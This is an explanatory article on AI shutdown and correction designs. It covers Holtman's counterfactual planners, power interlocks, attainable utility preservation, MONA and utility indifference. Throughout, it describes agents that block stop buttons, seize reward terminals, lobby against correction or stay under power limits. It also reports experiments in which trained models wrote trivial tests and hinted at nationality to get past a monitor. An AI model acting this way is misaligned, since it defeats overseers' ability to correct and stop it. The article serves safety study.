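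A heavy machine keeps moving for a while after its power is cut, so an immediate cut may not be the safest way to stop it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns that people can be hurt or killed while the machine coasts and tells operators to keep everyone out of the area until it stops. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which explains the same three categories in the American standard NFPA 79, recommends category 1 for emergencies. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, builders may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but category 2 only for a change of operating mode.

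Holtman's Null action doesn't fit any of these categories well. It leaves the power on, as a category 2 stop does, but includes no procedure for slowing the machine down. Its physical effect depends on the equipment. When no new command arrives, one motor controller may hold its position, and another may keep running at the last speed it was given. The compute core also keeps running, so only the value of *m* in its memory prevents the agent from acting. An engineer who applied wenglor's rule to the SI agent would want the stop to end with a power cut.

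A shutdown policy followed by a power cut would correspond to category 1. The policy has to work from any state the machine might be in, because the agent will have made no preparations. There may be no clear place to put the load down, or too little charge left in the battery to lower it. The designers also have to decide how much the policy should be able to do. A policy that searches for the best way to shut down needs its own goal, which may also be flawed. A short, fixed procedure is easier to check but will handle fewer situations well.

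How the crane should stop also depends on why someone pressed the button. If it is about to lift the wrong load, there is time to lower the load gently. If its sensors have failed, a shutdown policy that relies on them may lower the load onto someone. A fixed time limit on the policy would help, with separate hardware to cut the power when time runs out, provided the crane has a brake that holds the load without power. ABB's controller allows about a second for a robot arm, but an agent in charge of a chemical plant might need hours, and a faulty shutdown policy could do a good deal of damage in that time.

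Machine builders treat even a well-designed emergency stop as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains that nearly all machines must have one, available wherever someone might need it, but that it doesn't count as a primary means of reducing risk. For the crane, the primary protection might be a fence that keeps people out from under the load, which works even if nobody reaches the button in time.

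## Automatic limits on running time, planning horizon and power

A stop button works only if somebody presses it in time, so the SI agent also has two automatic interlocks. One stops the agent after a set number of steps, and the other stops it when its prospects become too good. The planning world leaves out both, just as it leaves out the button's effect.

The time limit is the condition t > T_max, where t counts the steps the agent has run. Holtman includes it in case the overseers become incapacitated. Suppose the crane takes one step per second and T_max is 28,800, an eight-hour shift. If the only supervisor collapses after an hour, the crane runs unsupervised for at most seven more hours. A T_max of 1,800 would cut this to half an hour. But someone would have to restart the crane 15 times a shift, and any of these stops could leave a load hanging because the agent doesn't prepare to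 stop. People who restart a machine every half hour may also stop checking it first.

A factual planner would have the same reason to interfere with the clock as with the button. The SI agent has no direct incentive to do so, because it plans as if it will run forever.

T_max limits how long an unsupervised agent can do harm, but not how much harm it can do in that time. A fast-improving agent might need only a small part of a shift to do a lot of harm.

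### Expected utility as a measure of power

The remaining interlock is the condition U_p > U_max, where U_p is the expected utility of the agent's best plan in the planning world, starting from the current state. Holtman intends it for an intelligence explosion, in which the agent's abilities grow rapidly and unexpectedly and it innovates too fast for anyone to press the button or correct it. The agent has to evaluate its plans at every step anyway, so comparing the result with the fixed number U_max takes almost no extra computation.

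Machine learning researchers usually treat U_p as a measure of intelligence. Holtman treats it as a measure of power, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in *Power: A New Social Analysis* (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects". By this definition, an agent can be powerful because it is clever, owns a lot of machinery or has influential friends. Russell compared power to energy, which keeps passing from one form into another, and warned that studying one form in isolation leads to serious practical errors. Limiting only an agent's computing speed would be this kind of error, because the agent could hire people to think for it. U_p counts anything the agent expects to help it earn reward.

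The agent that earns 10 per step with γ = 0.9 normally has a U_p of 100. Suppose U_max is 150 and the agent finds a way to double its output after three more steps at the usual rate. Those three steps contribute 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, and all later steps contribute 20 × 0.729 / 0.1 = 145.8. U_p rises to 172.9, above U_max, so the mode changes to stop and the agent does nothing instead of taking the first step of its new plan.

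How early the interlock trips depends on how far away the gain is:

| Steps before output doubles | U_p | Effect with U_max at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134.9 | Agent keeps working |
| 7 | 147.8 | Agent keeps working |
| 6 | 153.1 | Agent stops |
| 3 | 172.9 | Agent stops |
| 0 | 200 | Agent stops |

An agent that finds the plan ten steps ahead will therefore carry out four steps before the interlock stops it. Bigger gains trip the limit sooner. If output were about to grow tenfold, U_p would pass 150 when the growth was still 27 steps away.

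A factual planner that knew about the limit would try to stay under it. Doubling its output would get it stopped immediately, for a total of 0, so it might settle for a plan worth 149. Or it might first raise the stored value of U_max or corrupt the calculation of U_p, and then double its output. The SI agent has no direct incentive to do any of this, because in its planning world nothing happens when U_p passes 150. It compares 172.9 with 100, chooses to double its output, and stops.

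Because of the same indifference, the agent doesn't avoid becoming too powerful. If people restart it with the opportunity still there, it will choose the same plan and stop again. They have to remove the opportunity, raise the limit or change *R*, and they need to know what the plan was to decide which to do. They can't work that out from the number 172.9, and a learned planning world may be very hard to interpret. The agent may have invented a better conveyor belt, but finding a way to tamper with its reward signal or build a second, stronger agent can also trip the limit.

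### Where the measure goes wrong

If the designers double every reward, the agent will behave exactly as before, since the best plan is still the best. But U_p rises from 100 to 200 and the interlock trips at once. This is a nuisance, but people will notice it. Halving every reward is worse, because U_p falls to 50 and the agent's output can then triple without exceeding a U_max of 150. Designers therefore have to reset U_max whenever they change the reward function or γ.

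Russell described a human version of this problem. Two artists both want to paint well and to be rich. If one only paints well and the other only gets rich, we can't tell which of them has more power. An exact comparison requires two people with similar desires, one of whom achieves everything the other does and more. Similarly, U_p can show that an agent has become more powerful than it was yesterday under the same *R*, but a value of 150 under one reward function can't be compared with 150 under another.

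Designers could instead set the limit at, say, one and a half times the average U_p of the past week. This would adjust the limit to the scale of U_p, but an agent whose output grew slowly enough would never reach it.

Good luck can also trip the interlock. If a customer doubles a standing order, or the owners buy a second machine, U_p may rise above 150 even though the agent has done nothing unusual. The agent is more powerful by Russell's definition, so the measure is arguably right, but the owners will probably see the stop as a false alarm and raise U_max to 300. If the customer then cancels the extra order, the agent can triple its output before the interlock stops it.

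A more serious weakness is that U_p includes only power that earns reward. Suppose an agent earns 10 for every step in which a building stays at 20 degrees, and it already keeps the building at that temperature all the time. Its U_p is 100 and can't go higher. If the agent took over the local electricity grid to guard against a very rare power cut, U_p would hardly change.

The interlock also lets through harmful plans with small gains. The warehouse robot that blocks a fire exit moves 101 parcels instead of 100, and the agent that blocks its button before threatening people raises its total from 100 to 108. Both totals are far below a limit set 50% above normal. U_max protects against sudden large gains, and people still need the stop button for everything else.

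Finally, U_p is only as accurate as the agent's planning. A real agent only approximates the best plan, so its U_p leaves out the options it has missed. The agent can't carry out a plan it hasn't found, but it can acquire a capability for some minor reason and discover the main use later. For example, it might connect to a company network to fetch one file, then find one step later that the network would let it double its output. The interlock trips only at that point, when the agent already has the connection.

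### Penalties for gaining power, and measures of human power

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) proposed an older approach, which tries to make the agent avoid large changes in its own power. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to *R*. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it estimates how well it could achieve them if it tried, and it receives a penalty for any action that changes those estimates much. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), motivates the method by arguing that correcting a flawed reward function is futile if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. In the thesis's simple test environments, the method avoided side effects even when the auxiliary goals were random.

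Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty / scale.

For each auxiliary goal, the agent calculates how much it could achieve after action *a* and after a baseline action, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two. The scale is the total the agent could achieve across these goals after the baseline action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

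Suppose a robot earns 10 in a step if it takes the master key to a building, and 8 if it goes the long way round. It has two auxiliary goals, each worth 50 if it does nothing, so the scale is 100. With the key they would be worth 80 and 70, so the penalty is 30 + 20 = 50. If λ is 10, taking the key is worth 10 − 10 × 50/100 = 5. Going the long way round changes neither auxiliary value and is worth 8, so the robot goes the long way round.

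This method avoids some of the problems with U_max. The agent that took over the electricity grid would receive a penalty, because the grid would help it with many other goals. A lucky order from a customer would bring little or no penalty, since the order would arrive even if the agent did nothing. But the scale problem remains, because λ has to be set relative to the size of *R*. If the designers triple *R* without changing λ, taking the key is worth 30 − 5 = 25 and going round is worth 24, so the robot takes the key.

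The penalty is also part of what the agent maximizes, so the agent gains from any action that increases its power without changing the estimates. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection to penalties for tampering. An SI agent has no such reason to keep its U_p low.

Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method. It needs a full solution for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee how often the agent will do something undesirable. Their own method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple automatic checks. The agent pays a penalty when its action gets very different scores from a cautious baseline action. After each action, the program adjusts the penalty's strength:

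new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the loss (for example, 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't), α is the violation rate people are prepared to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the increase from one violation, so the long-run violation rate settles at no more than one in twenty.

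This guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the situations, provided that a high enough λ eventually rules out harmful actions. In tests on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. Violation rates came close to the targets in both tests. However, the program learns from violations that have already happened, so it suits mistakes that are tolerable if they are rare, and offers much less protection against an agent that needs to succeed only once.

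All these methods measure what the agent can do, but people mostly care about its power because it might reduce their own. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power, as it defines the term, is not inherently rivalrous, so an agent can gain power without anyone else losing any. People can also lose control of something important while the agent's U_p stays the same.

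Some researchers have therefore tried to measure human power directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes making human power the AI's objective, and argues that such an agent would have reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar objective and criticises attainable utility preservation for measuring lost options from the agent's perspective. These proposals need a model of how people behave, which is much harder to get right than a comparison between U_p and a number. They also make the measure part of the agent's goal, so the agent can exploit any mistake in it.

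One such mistake is to measure power by empowerment, a common metric for how much a person's actions can influence what happens later. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure of how likely people are to reach the goals they might have. It shows that a high score on the second measure guarantees some empowerment. But an assistant that maximizes empowerment may choose an interface that gives a person broad influence over irrelevant details instead of one that lets them reach every goal they might have. For example, it could give a cold person switches for a thousand coloured lamps but none for the heating. Russell's definition avoids this mistake because it counts only intended effects.

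### Planning only a few steps ahead

Designers can also limit an agent by shortening its plans. Holtman's short-horizon planner acts indefinitely, but at every step it builds a planning world that ends *N* steps later. By contrast, an agent under a time limit plans to work forever but stops when the limit is reached.

Suppose the agent can spend one step building a tool. It gets no reward in that step, but afterwards it gets 12 per step instead of 10. Without discounting, building the tool yields 12(*N* − 1) over a horizon of *N* steps and carrying on as usual yields 10*N*, so building it is better only when *N* is above 6. With *N* = 5, the agent compares 48 with 50 and carries on. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never builds the tool, even if it runs for a million steps.

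Holtman claims three benefits for this design. The agent never works on new capabilities that would benefit it only after more than *N* steps, so overseers have fewer kinds of plan to watch for. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

However, the agent also ignores the distant future when *R* is right about it. If skipping maintenance saves 1 per step but wrecks the machine after 20 steps, an agent with *N* = 5 has no reason to do any maintenance until the breakdown is within five steps, when it may be too late. Holtman's second benefit therefore depends on whether an agent that misjudges the distant future is more dangerous than one that ignores it.

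A short horizon weakens the incentive to block a stop button but doesn't remove it. A factual planner that expects a press after two steps earns 20 if it leaves the button alone and 10(*N* − 1) if it spends the first step blocking it, so it blocks the button whenever *N* is at least 4. A short horizon therefore works better as an addition to the SI agent's edited planning world than as a replacement for it.

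However, the combination also makes the power limit trip later. With γ = 0.9 and *N* = 5, U_p is normally about 41, so a limit 50% above normal is about 61. If output is due to double after three steps, U_p rises only to 54.8 and the agent keeps working. The interlock now trips two steps before the doubling instead of six. The agent is less likely to seek a distant gain, but people get less warning if it comes across one anyway.

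### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to get the safety of a short planning horizon while losing less long-term planning. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how developers train an agent, so it also works for language models, which may have no separate planning world to edit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its current reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to maximize

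*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the current action and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be in the long run. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The researchers analysed MONA with Everitt and colleagues' test for control incentives. They proved that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control both current and later ones. A MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing in training from setting up a trick that would increase its reward several steps later.

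They tested this in three environments where cheating takes more than one step. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote code that returned the list unchanged and tested it ten times on a list that was already in order. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward but did better on proper tests that the researchers had kept back.

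In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored more, with almost no penalties, because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

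The third environment was a small grid where the agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and pushing both into the hole. Agents trained with a longer horizon learned to do this, but MONA agents didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so an accurate overseer lets developers use a shorter horizon.

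Approval must not depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, the overseer let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and based its approval of the summary on the result. The agent soon learned to cheat again by passing nationality to the frozen copy.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and that it removes a training incentive for longer schemes without guaranteeing that the model won't pursue them for other reasons. An agent with a shorter horizon doesn't always earn less reward. In one example, an agent looking one step ahead gets 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. This makes it hard to prove that a given horizon rules out a given kind of cheating.

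MONA can also reduce performance, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have found the 37th move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still detect and fix.

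Much depends on whether developers can build a good enough overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed the grid results and then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples:

| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
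| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's own runs were a small pilot. They used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little chance to cheat by pushing in two.

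## Changing the reward function while the agent runs

Pressing a stop button ends a machine's useful work as well as the harm it is doing. Owners usually want to correct the machine's goal and let it keep running. Holtman therefore designed another counterfactual planner, the ITC agent, with an input terminal through which authorised people can send the compute core a new reward function at any time.

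His example starts with owners who want to maximise human happiness but can't put happiness into a formula. They first give the agent a reward function that counts smiling people. The agent discovers that certain drugs make people smile, so the owners upload a second version that ignores drug-induced smiles.

The terminal can also work as an emergency stop if engineers have prepared a reward function under which shutting down scores best. Holtman points out that such a function is hard to write because they have to decide what a safe shutdown looks like before the agent starts. With a terminal, they can wait until they see what the agent is doing wrong, then upload a function that refers to that activity and sets out the steps for ending it. The terminal could even accept spoken orders. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* gives the example of an order to stop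 taking shortcuts that involve driving over the cat.

However, whoever controls the terminal decides how the agent's actions will score, so an agent that plans ahead may try to control it.

### How an agent comes to seize its terminal

Holtman first describes an unsafe version, the ITF agent, which is a factual planner. He splits its surroundings into two parts. One is *i*, the digital signal that reaches the compute core from the terminal. The other is *x*, which is everything else, including the people and the terminal's own hardware. The signal is itself a reward function, and the agent's reward in each step is whatever that step's signal returns:

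*R*(*i*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁) = *i*ₜ(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁).

Suppose the current signal counts new paperclips, and the agent has two possible actions. It can make clips, or it can use its actuators to upload a function that returns 10^10000 whatever happens. Over two steps, with γ = 0.9, the comparison looks like this:

| First action | Reward in the first step | Reward in the second step | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
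| Make clips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 19 |
| Upload the huge function | 0 | 10^10000 | 0.9 × 10^10000 |

The ITF agent uploads the huge function. After that it has no reason to make clips, because every action scores the same. It can lose its reward only if somebody changes the function again, so it has a reason to guard the terminal.

People would probably try to stop the agent, but this hardly affects the result. If the agent has a 1% chance of winning the fight, the attempt has an expected reward of 9 × 10^9997. Even a chance of one in 10^9998 would give an expected reward of 90, compared with at most 19 for making clips. The ITF agent can set its own reward, so almost any chance of winning makes the attempt worthwhile. The agent with the stop button could gain only a limited amount, so it needed a chance of about 12% before blocking the button was worthwhile.

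A penalty for touching the terminal doesn't help much either. A penalty of a million barely reduces a reward with 10,000 digits, and a far larger one would still have the kind of loopholes that Soares and colleagues warned about.

Designers could limit the reward instead. Suppose the compute core rejects any function that returns more than 20 per step. Making clips forever is worth 100, while seizing the terminal in the first step and collecting 20 in every later step is worth 180. If a failed attempt loses only the first step's clips, the agent will try whenever its chance of success is above about 11%. The limit therefore deters only attempts with little chance of success.

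The ITF agent also has a reason to resist genuine corrections. Suppose drugs produce 100 smiles per step and jokes produce 20, and the agent predicts that the owners will upload the second function after two steps. If it leaves the terminal alone, it gets 100 + 90 from drugs and then 162 from the jokes it has to switch to, for a total of 352. If it can spend the first step blocking the terminal, it can use drugs in every later step, for a total of 900. So even an agent that can't upload functions of its own will try to keep people away from the terminal.

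### Rerouting the arrows

Holtman turns the ITF agent into the ITC agent with two edits to its planning world. In the ITF agent's diagram, an arrow runs from each future signal to the reward for that step. He reroutes these arrows to start from the current signal, *i*₀, so the current reward function scores every future step. He also deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's decisions, so the agent in the planning world can't respond to an update.

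In the paperclip example, making clips is still worth 10 + 9 = 19. The paperclip function now scores the second step too, so uploading the huge function is worth only 0 + 9 = 9, and the agent makes clips. It also has nothing to gain from fighting people for the terminal, since its score would be lower even if it were certain to win.

The same edits remove the reason to block a correction:

| Plan | Value to the ITF agent | Value to the ITC agent |
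|---|---|---|
| Leave the terminal alone | 352 | 1,000 |
| Spend the first step blocking it | 900 | 900 |

An update still takes effect in the learning world. The agent builds a new planning world at every step, so once the owners upload their second function, *i*₀ is that function. Drugs now score nothing and jokes are worth 200, so the agent switches to jokes. The agent had not planned for this change and did not need to agree to it.

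Even if the ITC agent predicts the update perfectly, the prediction doesn't affect its choice, so engineers can leave future signals out of the planning world. In his 2020 paper, Holtman says without proof that the equivalent agent behaves the same whether its program assumes the signal will never change or learns to predict it.

The agent also has no direct incentive to hide its mistakes. An ITF agent that gives people drugs loses a lot if its owners find out, whereas an ITC agent expects to lose nothing. But the ITC agent has no incentive to point them out either, and it will keep giving people drugs as efficiently as it can until the update arrives. The agent is indifferent only to the signal, so it might still take the terminal apart for spare parts.

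### Other agents that use their current reward function

Holtman wasn't the first to suggest scoring the future with the current reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-RF optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. If Θₜ stands for the reward function in force at step *t*, a standard agent planning at step *k* maximises

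Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ),

where *S*ₜ is the state at step *t*. A current-RF agent maximises

Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

instead. It gains nothing by arranging for a more generous function later.

This change alone doesn't make an agent accept corrections, because the agent may still protect its current goal for the reason Omohundro described. A new reward function causes a change of plan, known as time inconsistency (TI). Everitt and colleagues call an agent "TI-considering" if it foresees how a correction will alter its later actions. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and won't see any later reward functions.

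The agents are compared on a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the function. The agent can also walk over two other squares, which switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
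| Current-RF, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the two switches, and collects rocks |
| Current-RF, TI-ignoring | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The ITC agent matches the TI-ignoring one. In its planning world, a single policy controls every later step and is chosen to score well by the current reward function. The deleted arrows prevent this policy from receiving later signals.

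Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its future reward functions under two conditions. Rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force. The reward function must also be private, meaning it can't affect the agent's surroundings directly. If other people or machines could read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them the agent will cooperate. Holtman needs a similar condition for his 2020 agent.

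Which agent is better depends on what people most want to prevent. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from vandals and accidents, but also from its owners. An ITC agent does not protect its reward function from any of these, so people have to guard the terminal themselves. If an intruder uploads a new reward function, the agent will start to pursue it.

### Compensating the agent for a change

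Before Holtman drew these diagrams, he got the same behavior with a different method, which builds on Stuart Armstrong's work on utility indifference. When people change the agent's goal, the agent's program adds a reward equal to the utility the agent loses through the change.

Suppose the car factory from the background example runs indefinitely with γ = 0.9. Before people change its goal, the agent gets a reward of 20 per step by building ten petrol cars, so its discounted future reward is 200. After the change, it gets 10 per step by building electric cars, so its discounted future reward is 100. An extra reward of 100 at the moment of the change makes up the difference. The agent then expects 200 whether or not the change happens, and using resources to delay the change would only reduce its reward.

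The shutdown bonus had the same purpose, but its designers had to find the right size in advance. Here the program calculates the compensating reward at the moment of the change, so the amount stays correct if the agent's work becomes more valuable. Holtman considers this a major insight of Armstrong's. If people chose the amount at that moment instead, the agent would have a reason to lobby them for a larger one.

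Soares and colleagues studied a version of this method for a shutdown button. As Holtman reports it, the payment when someone presses the button is

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*_N | not pressed; *a*₁] − E[*U*_S | pressed; *a*₁],

where *a*₁ is the agent's earlier action, *U*_N is its normal utility and *U*_S is its utility for shutting down. The phrase "not pressed" causes a problem, because the agent can influence what it implies. Suppose the agent can bet its production for one step, making 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses. Before betting, it builds a small arm that will press the button if it loses. Now the button stays unpressed only if the agent wins, so the payment after a loss is based on the 20 cars it would have made by winning. The agent gets the value of a win either way.

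Holtman simulated this bet for chances of winning between 30% and 70%. An agent without compensation bet only at 70%, because losing the bet would also cost it the rest of its petrol car production. The agent with the formula above always bet. With Holtman's own correction, the agent considered only the expected number of cars, so it refused the bet below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted above that. He acknowledges that even this agent can fail the third requirement for a shutdown button, because it has no incentive to avoid building the arm and may cause the button to be pressed.

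The formula is also undefined when the agent is certain that someone will press the button, because the condition "not pressed" then has a probability of zero. Holtman tried removing the two conditions, but this gave the agent an unintended bonus. The calculation still started one step before the press, so it counted the agent's last action under both goals. Nine petrol cars built in that step counted as +18 under the old goal and −18 under the new one, which produced a bonus of 36. The bonus was worth more if it came sooner, and at high lobbying power the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

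### Holtman's balancing term

Holtman avoids these errors by starting both calculations from the agent's state when the change arrives. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, he gives the agent a reward function with two layers. People can replace the inner layer, the payload, through the terminal. The outer layer, the container, stays the same for the agent's whole life and computes the agent's reward from the current payload.

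The state of the world now has three parts, *i*, *p* and *x*. As before, *i* is the current payload function and *x* is the rest of the world. The new part, *p*, is the payload function from the previous step, so *i* and *p* differ only when an update has just arrived. The container reward for moving from one state to the next is

*R*_sl = *i*(*x*, *x*′) + V*_p(*ipx*) − V*_i(*ipx*).

A prime marks the value at the next step. V*_p(*ipx*) is the most reward an agent could expect from this state if *p* were its reward function forever, and V*_i(*ipx*) is the same for *i*. When there is no update, *i* equals *p* and the last two terms cancel. When there is an update, these terms add the reward the agent could have expected under the old function and subtract the reward it can expect under the new one.

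The method relies on the terminal keeping an accurate record of the previous function. Holtman calls this condition C1:

P(*i*′*p*′*x*′ | *ipx*, *a*) > 0 ⇒ *p*′ = *i*.

In words, no possible next state may record a "previous function" other than the one now in force. If C1 holds, the agent has the first of two safety properties, S1:

π*_sl(*ipx*) = π*_i(*ipx*) in every state.

Here π*_sl is the policy of the agent with the balancing term, and π*_i is the policy of an agent whose permanent goal is *i*. By S1, the two always choose the same action.

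The reason becomes clear if we work backwards from the end of the agent's life. The claim is that, including all payments, the agent expects exactly V*_p(*ipx*) from any state. Suppose this is true of the next step. By C1 the next *p* is the current *i*, so everything after this step is worth V*_i(*i*′*p*′*x*′). The agent therefore picks the action that maximises the expected value of

*i*(*x*, *x*′) + γV*_i(*i*′*p*′*x*′).

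An agent with *i* as its permanent goal maximises the same quantity, so it picks the same action and expects V*_i(*ipx*). Adding the payment V*_p − V*_i brings the total to V*_p(*ipx*), so the claim also holds for this step.

The second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals. To express this in symbols, Holtman splits the rule by which the world changes into P^I, which determines the next signal, and P^X, which determines the rest. He then compares two worlds in which different rules control the signal, P^I1 and P^I2, but P^X is the same. S2 holds if

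π*¹_sl(*ipx*) = π*²_sl(*ipx*)

for every state and every pair of such rules. So the agent takes the same action now whether its owners, a rival company or a random number generator will choose its next goal.

S2 needs C1 and a further condition, C2:

P^X(*x*′ | *i*₁*p*₁*x*, *a*) = P^X(*x*′ | *i*₂*p*₂*x*, *a*).

This means that if someone changes only the signals inside the compute core, the rest of the world must carry on as before unless the agent acts differently. S2 then follows from S1, because the agent plans as if *i* were permanent, *i* rewards only what happens in *x*, and under C2 the future signals do not influence *x*.

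In practice, C2 means that no sensor outside the core may read the copy of the signal that the core is using. A sensor may read the signal inside the terminal, even if the two always match. Holtman found that his earlier agent could exploit a failure of a similar condition by building a device that looks inside the core and slows electric car production only if the agent's sole reward function is the one for electric cars. The real agent's function also contains the old goal and the compensation rule, so the device never slows the real factory. It does slow the imaginary factory in the V*_i calculation, which reduces the amount that the program subtracts and makes the compensation too large. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the extra compensation sooner.

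Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. He first suggested shielding the core and surrounding it with noise generators. But a less capable agent might wrongly believe that its device could see through the shielding, and the incentive depends only on what the agent believes. He then changed the correction term so that such a device would have no effect. For the learning agent in his 2020 paper, engineers instead build C1 and C2 into the structure of the learned model. That agent satisfies S2 from the moment people switch it on, however little it knows about the world.

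According to Holtman, the ITC agent behaves exactly like the 2020 agent but is easier to understand. The compensation method needed dense proofs of its safety properties, whereas it is easy to see that the ITC agent's planning world has no path from a future signal to a reward. The ITC agent also receives no compensation that a self-sabotage device could increase.

### The car factory with and without the balancing term

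The simulation in the 2020 paper uses the car factory described earlier, with the same 25 steps and rewards, but with a terminal in place of the button. Holtman tested eight values between 0 and 5 for the agent's lobbying power, which is the number of steps by which one round of lobbying delays the update.

The agent without a balancing term again lobbied whenever it had any lobbying power. The protected agent, which has the term, never lobbied. At every setting, it built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the update and then switched to electric cars.

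The simulated agents know exactly how their world works, and the simulator finds the best possible plan for them. The result therefore checks the mathematics but provides little evidence of how a trained system would behave. Lobbying is also the only way an agent can interfere in this factory, so Holtman could define a perfectly safe agent as one that never lobbies. When he gave the simulated people a second way to respond, some lobbying returned.

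The protected agent also doesn't protect people from their own mistakes. If they change their minds again and upload the petrol car reward function, the agent goes back to building petrol cars, even if this contributes to runaway global warming.

### The claim to meet all five requirements

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, first released in 2019, contains an earlier version of the balancing term for a button that switches the agent from a normal goal to a shutdown goal. He claims that this agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, but his support for the claim varies a good deal between requirements.

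He proves that the agent meets the first and fifth. After a press it acts exactly like an agent that has only the shutdown goal, and before a press it acts like one that has only the normal goal, apart from a small addition that protects its equipment.

The second and third, which concern preventing and causing a press, depend on how engineers build the button. Holtman ran a simulation in which the agent could press or disable its button in the third step. If interfering with the button reduced car production in that step by 1%, the agent left it alone. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and if production rose by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button. Engineers therefore have to make sure that interfering with the button always lowers the agent's reward.

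He suggests a remote centre that regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to keep pursuing its normal goal. If the messages stop, the agent's program treats this as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the centre's key, and either would take a lot of resources away from building cars.

The fourth requirement covers successors and sub-agents. Soares and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behavior in its successors. Holtman attributes this partly to a model that places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to guard it. In his own model the reward function is part of the world. He proves that the agent has an incentive to preserve even the part that applies after the stop button is pressed, as long as there is some chance of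 the button being pressed. He argues, but does not prove, that an agent unsure of its future tasks will usually prefer sub-agents it can stop. His claim to meet all five requirements therefore rests partly on proof, partly on careful construction and partly on a prediction about what agents will prefer.

The proofs also apply only in non-hostile worlds, where nothing forces or tempts the agent to give up its reward function. Holtman gives two examples of hostile worlds. In one, the Unstoppable Weasel gets into the compute core and chews the wiring, which no design can survive. In the other, the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied against the button press like any unprotected agent.

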